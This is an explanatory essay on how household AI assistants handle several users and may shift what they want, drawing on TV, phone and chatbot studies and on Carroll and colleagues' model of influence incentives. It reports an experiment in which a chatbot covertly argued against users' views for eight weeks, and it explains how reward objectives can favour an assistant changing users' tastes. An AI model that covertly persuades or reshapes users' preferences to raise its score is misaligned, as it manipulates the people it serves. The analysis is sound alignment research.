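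Dividing decisions by topic still seems the best starting point, provided the whole family sets the division and can change it. Allergies and safety should be fixed limits that no preference can outweigh, however strong. It would also help if people could see why a decision went against them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a system that treats preferences as arguments for or against an action and recalculates their strength as new information arrives. In its case study, a robot mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care during a frailty assessment. People could inspect such a system and object to a particular argument, which is hard to do with a numerical weight stored in a log. A single case study can't show whether a tired family would take the time to do this.

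### What voice recognition and profiles can fix

If the assistant recognises who is speaking, it can keep Josie's requests apart from her parents'. Her record then shows that she asks only for film songs both before and after school starts, and that only the number of requests changes. Profiles also keep one person's choices from "polluting" another's, which is what the soap operas did for Lara on Netflix.

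Keeping a separate history for each person can also help an assistant understand requests. *PEC-Home* (2026), which studies how assistants interpret the increasingly short commands people give at home, describes a design in which a language model selects the relevant person's history before interpreting a command. "Make it cosy" could then mean dim lights for Ellen and more heating for Dev. If the model selects the wrong person, it will interpret the command using the wrong habits.

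When people share an account without separate profiles, software can only partly tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues tried to do so using only film ratings. One of their methods starts by randomly dividing the films between two imagined people. It works out a taste profile for each, moves every film to the person whose profile better predicts its rating, and repeats. They tested it on 272 real two-person households, after merging each pair's ratings, and on 300 artificial pairs of Netflix customers. The method clearly beat chance for 88 per cent of the artificial pairs but only 41 per cent of the real households. People who live together may have more similar tastes than strangers do, but the Netflix customers had also rated at least 500 films each, which gave the method plenty of data.

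Voice recognition is much better at telling household members apart, but it identifies the speaker, who isn't always the person who wants something. When the father in Garg and Sengupta's study repeated his son's request for Justin Bieber, even a perfect system would have credited the request to the father. Voice recognition also can't show who accepted a dinner that four people ate, or who turned down the heating by hand. And when Alexa doesn't recognise a voice, it chooses music based on what the household has been playing, so whoever plays the most music still has the most influence on what a visitor hears.

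Profiles don't settle conflicts either. When Ellen and Josie are both in the kitchen, the assistant still has to choose one song, even if it knows both their tastes perfectly. Each is exposed to what it chooses for the other, so an experiment on such an assistant would need to randomise whole households.

### Children's preferences and parents' authority

With children, the assistant also has to decide whose wishes should count. A mother interviewed by Apthorpe and colleagues said that her youngest son had put hundreds of dollars' worth of toys in the family's Amazon basket and the family caught it at the last second. The toys in the basket were strong evidence of what he wanted, but his parents were entitled to remove them.

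Doing whatever the child asks would ignore that authority and treat the child's tastes as more settled than they are. At eight, Josie asks for film songs partly because she knows them. She can't ask for kinds of music she has never heard, and if the assistant keeps playing the film songs she asks for, she will hear less of those other kinds.

Doing what the parent wants has problems too. Ellen and Dev may disagree about whether Josie can have a third story, and then the answer depends on which of them the assistant hears. Few people would question parents' right to set an eight-year-old's bedtime or control her spending, but it would be odd to let them decide which jokes she finds funny. Their authority also shrinks as a child grows. A mother in the same interviews had about six security cameras in the main areas of her home, and her teenage son considered them an invasion of his privacy.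 She said that wasn't their purpose, but her intentions didn't answer his objection.

Existing controls handle only part of this. On Google's speakers, a parent can add a child's account, have the speaker learn the child's voice, and block purchases, music or YouTube, according to Parent Zone's *Understanding smart toys and connected speakers*. Android Authority has criticised the main companies' profiles because they often offer only "child", "teen" and "adult", and mostly restrict shopping and media rather than which devices in the home a child can control. Kit would be a "teen" both at fourteen, when the assistant arrived, and at seventeen. Zeng and Roesner's app offered a more flexible option for parents who were happy for a child to use a device under adult supervision.

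An assistant could at least keep a child's requests separate from her parents' rules and hopes. "Josie goes to bed at half past seven" is Ellen's rule. If the assistant stores it as Josie's preference, it will mistake three years of obedience for agreement. Ellen's hope that Josie will learn to love folk music might be a reason to play her some, but not to stop playing the songs she asks for.

*Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies of language models in family education and found limited evidence on long-term personalisation and on how families negotiate authority and rules. Josie is eight when the assistant arrives and eleven by the end of its third year, and over that time more decisions should become hers. The assistant can't tell from her requests when to make that change, because she may ask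 for a later bedtime every night from the age of eight. Her parents will have to decide when to allow it, and then tell the assistant.

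## Measured changes in what people want after living with a device

Josie will want different things at eleven than she did at eight, with or without an assistant in the kitchen. To know how much the assistant contributed, a researcher would have to compare what she wants at eleven with what she would have wanted without it. The difference is an induced preference shift, the part of a preference change that would not have happened under a stated alternative. The baseline is the course her preferences would have taken under that alternative, which might be life with no assistant or with one that treats every family alike. The size of the shift depends on which baseline the researcher chooses.

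Nobody can observe Josie both with and without the device, so researchers compare groups whose access to a device differs by chance, or at least for reasons unrelated to what they want. No such study of families with household assistants seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies of television, phones and chatbots. In all three cases, researchers have found it easier to show a change in what people said or did than a change in what they wanted.

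### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) used a survey of the same 2,700 Indian households in 2001, 2002 and 2003, spread across 180 places, most of them villages. Cable television had reached 65 of the places by 2001, and 94 still had none in 2003. The other 21 gained it during the survey, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged neighbours to connect. In those places, the share of people who had watched television in the past week rose by about 40 percentage points. Many of the most popular programmes were soap operas about city families, in which the women had more schooling and fewer children than the rural women watching them.

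Jensen and Oster measured how each woman's answers changed when cable arrived in her village, and compared this with the change over the same period in villages where access stayed the same. Villages with cable were richer and more crowded than villages without it, so comparing their answers directly would have mixed the effects of cable with those of wealth and crowding.

At the start of the comparison, the average woman thought a husband was justified in beating his wife in 1.6 of the six situations the interviewers described. Cable lowered that number by 0.19. Among women who wanted another child, 55 per cent hoped for a boy, and cable lowered that share by 12 percentage points. Cable also increased the say women reported having in household decisions, by about as much as five and a half extra years of schooling did. The villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average.

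Of these three measures, hoping for a boy is the closest to a preference. Having a say in decisions is a fact about a woman's circumstances, and her view of beating is a moral judgement. All three are answers to an interviewer, so the shift could be expression change, because soap operas may have taught women which answers an educated visitor would approve of. Jensen and Oster recognised this problem and looked for outcomes that are harder to misreport. Cable reduced the number of new children and pregnancies by 0.09 per woman per year, from an average of 0.14, and raised school enrolment among girls aged six to ten by about 6 percentage points.

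Births are hard to misreport, but women may have fewer babies even if the number they want hasn't changed. Some may always have wanted longer gaps between births and only recently learned about contraception or persuaded their husbands. Cable made no significant difference to whether women under 35 said they wanted more children, so some births may only have been postponed.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and reproduced most of it, but they found no effect on women with no education, who made up 54 per cent of the panel. They also found that the original paper had misdescribed one of the questions about beating. The paper described it as being about a wife whose parents had not handed over expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Answers to this question changed more than answers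 to the others. Without it, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. The effect disappeared when they counted only women who rejected beating in every situation.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones add that 21 villages are too few to detect effects of this size reliably, which makes any statistically significant result more likely to be a fluke. The study is still reasonable evidence that cable changed what some educated women told interviewers, but the comparison with five years of schooling is too fragile to rely on.

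### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

A larger study, *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008), followed the spread of Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, across 3,475 areas between 1970 and 1991. The families on screen were far smaller than viewers' families. In 115 Globo soap operas, 72 per cent of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21 per cent had one.

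When Globo's signal reached an area, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 6 per cent of the average. If 100 women in 1,000 would otherwise have had a baby that year, about 94 did. The effect was similar to that of two more years of schooling. The chance fell by 11 per cent among women aged 35 to 44 but did not change significantly among those under 25, which suggests that women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later.

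Governments had handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so Globo probably did not choose places where families were already shrinking. Consistent with this, births began to fall only after the signal arrived, and a signal in a neighbouring area had no effect.

Brazil's fertility rate halved between 1970 and 1991, from 5.8 children per woman to 2.9, and most of that fall would have happened without television. Someone who compared one town before and after Globo arrived might therefore have overestimated television's effect by crediting it with the whole fall.

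La Ferrara and colleagues also looked for signs that the stories themselves mattered. A rival network that relied on programmes from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was stronger among women close in age to that year's heroines. Parents who could receive Globo's signal were also more likely to name their children after the main characters.

The census recorded births but not attitudes, so the study has to infer what people wanted from what they did. The names parents gave their children may be its best evidence that wants changed, because one name costs no more than another and parents seldom choose one to please an interviewer. But some parents may have already liked a certain kind of name and learned a new one of that kind from television. Learning about an option can change what people choose without changing their tastes, and the studies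 of AI have the same ambiguity.

### Habit formation on phones

Unlike the two television studies, experiments with phones can show what happens when people give up a device, because researchers can pay people to use their phones less and then stop paying.

Economists call a product habit-forming if using it today increases a person's demand for it tomorrow. They often model this with a stock of past use, which grows with each use and shrinks over time. The larger the stock, the more the person wants to use the product. In a simple version, tomorrow's stock is *ρ*(*s* + *x*), where *s* is today's stock, *x* is today's use and *ρ* is the fraction that remains the next day. If Dev Marsh starts listening to one news summary a day and *ρ* is 0.9, his stock reaches 4.7 after a week and levels off at 9 after a couple of months. If he then stops, it falls to 4.3 in a week and to almost nothing in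 a month.

If phones work like this, people who temporarily cut their use should keep using them less after the reason for the cut has gone. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021) with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

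While the payments lasted, this group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than the comparison group, a 39 per cent reduction. The difference was 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended, about a third of the original effect, and 12 minutes in the following three weeks, about a fifth. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, less than 2 minutes would remain after another twelve weeks, though two measurements are weak evidence for such a forecast.

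These results are strong evidence that a few weeks of different behaviour can change later behaviour, but weaker evidence that people's wants changed, because many participants had wanted to use their phones less from the start. Allcott and colleagues offered some participants, chosen independently of the payments, a tool for setting daily limits that were hard to override. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day.

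The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spent on these apps, meaning time they would not have chosen in advance. The payments may have weakened an urge people already wished they didn't have. Consistent with this, the paid group reported afterwards that their screen time was closer to their ideal. An assistant that inferred preferences from minutes of use would have recorded a loss of interest in social media, even though some people were getting closer to what they had wanted all along.

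Participants also said they would give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. That amount measures how much they valued help in cutting down, so it doesn't show whether they valued Facebook or YouTube less after using them less for a while.

People understood the habit surprisingly well, and closely forecast how much they would use the apps after the payments ended. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. Someone who expects to be paid for low use in three weeks has a reason to start cutting down now, but participants cut down only 12 per cent as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for their habits. Ellen Marsh could likewise accept the assistant's dinner tonight while knowing that a month of doing so will make it harder to go back to her mother's notebook.

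The participants in the experiment volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people used their phones more than usual. But screen time and the effect of the limits stayed fairly steady over the three months, so the pandemic probably didn't produce the main results.

### Choosing whom to confide in

The most direct evidence that talking to an AI changes preferences concerns emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and the two exchanged messages for five minutes. The analysis included 944 people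 across two versions of the experiment, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Afterwards, participants chose a conversation partner for the next time they had such an experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

Most of the gap between the two groups seems to have come from people who liked the idea of an AI less after talking to a human, rather than from people won over by the chatbot. Before the conversation, 67.7 per cent of those who went on to talk to an AI had already chosen one, as had 62.2 per cent of those who went on to talk to a human. Support for AI then rose by about 2 points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the change within either, because the wording of the question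 changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger" and the experiment had no group that went without a conversation.

The human alternative was also modest. It was a stranger from the same online panel who typed about 15 words at a time, compared with the AI's 57. Many people have a friend or relative who would do better.

Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to vent to or talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

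| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The overall rise of 6.5 points in the bottom row is the least informative result about ChatGPT's effect. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial has no baseline without AI, and other things that changed opinions that month could have contributed to the rise. Comparing the groups is more useful. Choosing AI became about 13 points more common in the personal group than in the non-personal group. This difference estimates the induced preference shift from a month of personal conversations relative to a month of non-personal ones.

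However, the personal group was already 11 points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group on the first day, a gap that chance would rarely produce if each group had about 330 people. One possible cause is uneven dropout. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding those who missed tasks, skipped surveys or barely used the chatbot. People who hated telling a machine about their problems had more reason to quit the personal group than the non-personal one. Shi and colleagues adjusted for what people chose on the first day, but that can't correct for differences in how they would have responded to the following month. If the people who stayed were those warming to the chatbot, the 13-point estimate is too high.

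It is also unclear whether personal conversation caused the shift towards AI. Emotional support accounted for 43 per cent of conversations in the personal group and only 10 per cent in the open-ended group, yet choosing AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group. A few such conversations may be enough, or people may come to like a chatbot more when they can choose the subject. Participants whose chatbot often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, but people who already enjoyed confiding in it probably shared more feelings for it to validate.

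These figures all measure what people said they would choose. Nobody checked whether they called their friends less often. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, 72 per cent still wanted a human for personal matters, including some who also wanted an AI.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A second large trial found almost no change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

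Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because in ordinary life a chatbot can't make anyone sit through such a conversation.

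Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that if AI could easily talk people into things, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with obvious success, yet no such effects are visible outside experiments. This is a fair reason to doubt that dramatic shifts are common. It is a weaker reason to doubt small ones, because nobody would notice a 1-point shift without an experiment like that of Velez and colleagues.

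The trial has a better baseline for its question than Shi and colleagues' trial, because its two groups differed only in the covert arguments. It can't show what eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot did to people, because both groups had one.

### Why one effect is larger than the other

The two trials measured different kinds of preference. Many adults have argued about taxes or trade for years, and their friends and party share their views. Far fewer have a settled opinion about whether to discuss a bad week with a chatbot. In Shi and colleagues' month-long trial, 71 per cent of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

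The participants were also learning about a product. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had originally wanted a human ended up rating AI support as highly as those who had chosen AI had rated it at the start. A person can keep wanting the same thing, such as a sympathetic hearing without being judged, but change their mind about where to find it. Their choice then changes, and so does the assistant's best guess about what to offer them.

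Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found that such opinions can form within weeks. They had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week to a plain new chatbot, and by the third week the participants increasingly saw it the way they saw their own companions. The study measured what people thought of the chatbot, not what they wanted from it.

People's choices about unfamiliar products can change a lot without any change in what they want. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The people swayed toward the worse fund presumably still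 wanted to make money as much as before, but they had accepted bad advice about how to do it. They accepted it just as readily when the chatbot came from a bank with a disclosed interest in the sale.

Spending can change while beliefs stay much the same. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial of about 4,000 Americans in July 2026, in which some participants had up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI. The AI generally advised them to spend less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of the economy largely unchanged. If a household assistant gave the same advice and a family followed it, the assistant's purchase history would show lower spending, whether or not anyone in the family had come to value thrift.

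One conversation moved political opinion much more than eight weeks of covert argument, and other experiments suggest this was because of how much argument people heard rather than because the persuasion was open. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Telling the AI to supply facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by about 12 points. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the effect was clearly smaller.

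Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, trace AI's advantage over champion debaters to the amount of information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. An open conversation about one policy leaves room for dozens of facts, but a covert persuader has to wait for the policy to come up and then keep its remarks short enough to go unnoticed.

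Most of a household assistant's influence probably takes neither form. The Marshes' assistant suggests a stir-fry at twenty to six, without arguing that slow cooking is a waste of time. They eat it and become a little more used to eating stir-fries. That is closer to trying a new conversation partner or spending three weeks off Instagram than to hearing a case about economic policy. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is reassuring about slipped-in opinions, but we can't infer much from it about repeated experience.

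### From weeks to years

The results of a short trial can't simply be projected forward. If people in Shi and colleagues' personal group had kept changing at the same rate, all of them would have chosen AI by the sixth month. The change must slow at some point, but a trial that ends on day 28 can't show when. It may slow early if it comes from learning about the product, because people only need to discover once that a chatbot is a patient listener.

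The covert persuasion result could imply very different effects over three years, depending on how much of each shift lasts. If every eight weeks adds 1 point and nothing fades, the total after three years would be nearly 20 points, about as much as the one open conversation. If only 30 per cent of the accumulated shift survives each eight-week period, the total levels off at about 1.4 points (1/(1 − 0.3)). The phone experiment suggests fading at about that speed, but habits and opinions may fade differently. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, which is too short to distinguish between these two cases.

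Daily use of an assistant also keeps renewing effects that would otherwise fade. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, limits on phone use reduced it by 22 minutes a day. Their model predicts that removing self-control problems altogether would eventually reduce it by 48 minutes a day, because using a phone less on one day would weaken the habit on the next. The larger number depends on assumptions about how habits form and fade, but it gives good reason to think that a trial of a few weeks can miss more than half of a habit's long-run effect.

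Early measurements can also overstate later effects. Jensen and Oster cite anthropologists in Brazil who thought that television was most influential in its first years, when people watched it most intently. In the Indian villages that had cable by 2002, women's answers changed a lot in the first year and less in the second.

The phone and chatbot trials recruited individuals, whereas television reached whole communities. If Dev's taste for quick dinners makes Ellen cook slow ones less often, a trial that recruited only Dev would miss part of the effect on the family. Averages can hide effects too. Globo showed every viewer the same small families, so it shifted preferences mostly in one direction. A personalised assistant might lead one household towards spicy food and its neighbours away from it, and the average shift across the two could be zero.

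Age may matter more than any of this. Shi and colleagues' participants were about 40 on average and had spent decades confiding in other people before they tried a chatbot. The Indian survey covered women aged 15 and over. None of these studies measured how a device changes the preferences of someone who, like Josie, has lived with it since the age of eight.

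## Why training for satisfaction can reward changing the user

As far as anyone knows, Globo earned nothing extra when its viewers had smaller families. The change was a side effect of soap operas that Globo made for other reasons. A household assistant can also change a family as a side effect, but a company might train it on a score that rises when the family changes. The training objective then has an influence incentive, meaning that the behaviour that scores best changes what the users want.

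"Incentive" here refers to how behaviour is scored, not to what the assistant intends. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it can produce behaviour that changes people in ways no engineer had in mind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that ranking systems and engagement targets can shape what people choose next without anyone intending harm. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, fast videos, and may shorten its users' attention spans. Training may reward this change if people with short attention spans give the recommender higher scores, but otherwise the change is only a side effect.

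### Ten nights of takeaway

Suppose an assistant suggests what to have for dinner each night and the Marshes always take the suggestion. At first, they rate a home-cooked dinner 6 out of 10 and a takeaway 4. Ten takeaways permanently change their tastes, so that they rate takeaways 9 and home cooking 2. Without the assistant, they would cook every night and keep rating home cooking 6.

Over *H* nights, cooking scores 6*H*. Takeaway scores 4 on each of the first ten nights and 9 on each night after that, for a total of 9*H* − 50. Cooking leads by 96 to 94 after 16 nights, but takeaway leads by 103 to 102 after 17 nights and by 220 to 180 after 30.

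An assistant trained to maximise the total of 30 nightly ratings would therefore score best by suggesting takeaway from the first night, despite ten poor ratings. All the ratings are sincere, and the Marshes enjoy the later takeaways. But by their original tastes, 30 takeaways are worth only 120. The score rewards the assistant for changing the Marshes' tastes, whereas in Ellen's case a feedback loop misled the assistant but nothing rewarded her log's slide from folk to pop.

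### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number scoring the result. The standard version has a single reward function, so it treats preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which has five parts.

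| Symbol | Meaning | In the takeaway example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states *s* of the world outside the person's head | How many takeaways the family has had |
| Θ | The possible sets of preferences θ | The original tastes and the changed tastes |
| *A* | The actions *a* open to the system | Suggest cooking or suggest takeaway |
| *T* | The probability of each next state and next set of preferences, given the present ones and the action | The tenth takeaway changes the family's tastes |
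| *R* | The reward *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s′*) that a person with preferences θ gives when action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′* | 6 or 4 at first, 2 or 9 later |

The system's actions can affect the next θ through *T*. Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" because it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change in θ is not always a change in preferences. For example, someone who has just eaten will rate any dinner lower but still like the same food.

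Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inactive system, which does nothing at every step. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if it makes any possible sequence of preferences more or less likely than under the inactive system. An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the person, not just some of them.

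This definition is deliberately broad. It includes cases where the best behaviour changes people but the change adds nothing to the score, which many people would call a side effect. Carroll and colleagues contrast it with an earlier, narrower definition by Everitt and others, under which an incentive exists if the system could score differently by controlling the person's preferences directly. The takeaway incentive meets both definitions because the higher ratings come from the new tastes.

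For a household assistant, inactivity could mean answering questions but never suggesting dinner, or it could mean having no assistant in the home at all. The choice between these definitions affects what counts as influence.

### Whose ratings count

When preferences change, "maximise the family's satisfaction" is no longer a single objective, because someone has to choose which preferences to use when scoring each night. Three simple options are the preferences at the time (θₜ), at the end (θₕ) and at the start (θ₀). Each formula below sums the rewards over all steps, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *H* − 1.

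| Objective | Formula | 30 nights of takeaway | 30 nights of cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | 220 | 180 |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(θₕ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | 270 | 180 |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(θ₀; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | 120 | 180 |

Final reward favours takeaway most strongly because it uses the family's changed tastes to score the first ten nights too, so dinners that the family disliked at the time now count as 9s. Takeaway leads by 90 to 60 as soon as the tastes change, on the tenth night.

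Under real-time reward, the people eating each dinner judge it, which seems fairer, but adding up ratings from different times assumes that a 9 from the changed family is worth more than a 6 from the original one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person at first gives 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences them. Once influenced, the same person gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. This person prefers that the system do nothing, both before and after being influenced, yet real-time reward favours influencing them at every step except the last, because the influenced person gives higher marks for everything. An assistant that made the Marshes easier to please could likewise raise its score against their wishes.

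We can tell from the numbers whether the objective rewards a change, but not whether the change is bad or illegitimate. If the example used "vegetables" in place of "takeaway" and "chips" in place of "cooking", the arithmetic would be the same and many parents would be delighted.

### The theorem on long horizons

An influence incentive doesn't require a large change in ratings. Suppose the ten takeaways had raised the family's rating of takeaway to only 6.1. Takeaway would still overtake cooking, but not until night 211. An assistant scored over a year would therefore be rewarded for the change, even though the difference would be too small to matter in a month's trial.

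Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their theorem applies to a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions, deterministic outcomes, and exactly two sets of preferences. They also assume that the preferences change only if the system takes a particular action in a particular reachable state, and that they can never change back.

Under these conditions, suppose that once the person's preferences have changed, some policy earns a long-run average reward per step that is more than some positive amount ε above the best average any policy can earn without ever changing them. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies change the person's preferences.

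The proof works because changing someone loses a limited amount of satisfaction, while the satisfaction gained keeps growing. In the takeaway example, the gap between the two totals is 3*H* − 50, which grows by 3 with each extra night and eventually becomes positive. The example meets all the theorem's conditions if the state records how many takeaways the family has had and the tenth takeaway is treated as the action that changes their tastes.

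The theorem doesn't cover real families, because they can go back to cooking and no fixed number of takeaways is certain to convert them. But causing a change that usually lasted for years could still earn more reward for the same reason. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training might never find. To find it, an assistant would have to try ten poor suggestions in a row, and the training method would have to attribute good ratings weeks later to those suggestions.

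### Reward lock-in

Initial reward protects the Marshes' home cooking, but it would equally protect any other starting preference. Suppose the company measured their tastes during a kitchen renovation, when they rated takeaway 9 and cooking 2. Over the next 30 nights, takeaway would score 270 and cooking 60, even if the family changed its mind the day the renovation ended. The highest-scoring assistant would never suggest a home-cooked dinner, even if a few would revive the family's old tastes.

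Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for when a system keeps serving the preferences people had when they were measured, which may stop people from growing out of them. Measuring again might not help, because a family that has eaten only takeaway may say it wants takeaway.

Initial reward can also favour moving people away from their starting preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him because that satisfies his initial preferences. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the objective doesn't count his new view.

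Preferences can also get stuck without any reward for keeping them in place. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people whose personal assistants pull them towards the values the assistants have on record. At each step, a person's values *V* move towards the assistant's record *M* by α(*M* − *V*) and towards what suits their present circumstances, *E*, by *w*(*E* − *V*). The assistant updates its record towards the person's values at a learning rate λ. The full model also includes the influence of friends and random exploration.

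A simplified case, without friends or exploration, shows how this can hold people back. If λ is zero, *M* stays at 0 even though circumstances have moved to 1. With α at 0.3 and *w* at 0.1, the two pulls balance when *V* is 0.25, so the person gets only a quarter of the way. If the record keeps learning, it follows the person and they eventually reach 1. In the full model, circumstances keep changing too, so even a record that learns can lag behind and hold people back. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that keeping the strength of the pull, α, constant could stop people from adapting in time and lock in their values. They suggest that a more adaptive form of alignment may be preferable. They assume the pull rather than measure it, so their model can't show how strongly a real assistant holds anyone back.

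### Why short horizons don't remove every incentive

An assistant scored only on tonight's rating would suggest cooking, because cooking would score 6 and takeaway 4. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the incentive to change the user in the takeaway example, and in any other case where the influence takes longer than the horizon to work. For this reason, some engineers have recommended keeping systems "myopic", so that they optimise only the next step.

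But a short horizon can also hide later losses in satisfaction. Suppose instead that takeaway is a treat the family rates 7, against 6 for cooking, and that each takeaway lowers its rating of the next night's meal by 2 points, whatever that meal is. An assistant scored one night at a time suggests takeaway every night. It gets 7 on the first night and 5 on every night after that, a total of 152 over 30 nights. Cooking every night would have scored 180. An assistant scored on the whole month would have avoided this loss.

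In Carroll and colleagues' example, a clickbait headline wins a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow. They report that YouTube explored longer time horizons, partly to reduce clickbait, and that this worked. But they add that a longer horizon could also let a system discover strategies that take time, such as making people addicted.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how much longer the viewer would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the prediction depended on everything that happened later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps deploying such a system, collecting new data and retraining its predictions, the system will eventually behave as if it had planned over the whole session, provided the predictions are accurate enough. An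 assistant that chose each dinner by predicting whether the family would renew its subscription could end up with a horizon of a year, even though its engineers had trained it only to choose one dinner at a time.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three above. The table adds the dinner each would favour over 30 nights in the original takeaway example.

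| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Favoured dinner | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Takeaway | Rewards turning people into more generous raters |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Takeaway | Ignores earlier objections, so any change that people end up endorsing can pay |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Cooking | Locks in early preferences, can still reward influence, and can leave people unhappy |
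| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step with an inactive system | Cooking | Gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system may not alter their natural course | Cooking | Forbids helpful influence and may allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, counting one step only | Cooking | Overlooks delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
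| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Requires a contested choice, and can still move people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Cooking | Often allows nothing but inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, permits influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that can't be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher would all consider indecision the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

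Few household decisions are so clear. In the takeaway example, a single takeaway loses 2 points by the family's original tastes, so ParetoUD allows only cooking, which is what would have happened without an assistant. ParetoUD would also stop an assistant from introducing a family to vegetables they first rated below chips. This safeguard has a serious drawback, since many people would like an assistant to broaden their tastes.

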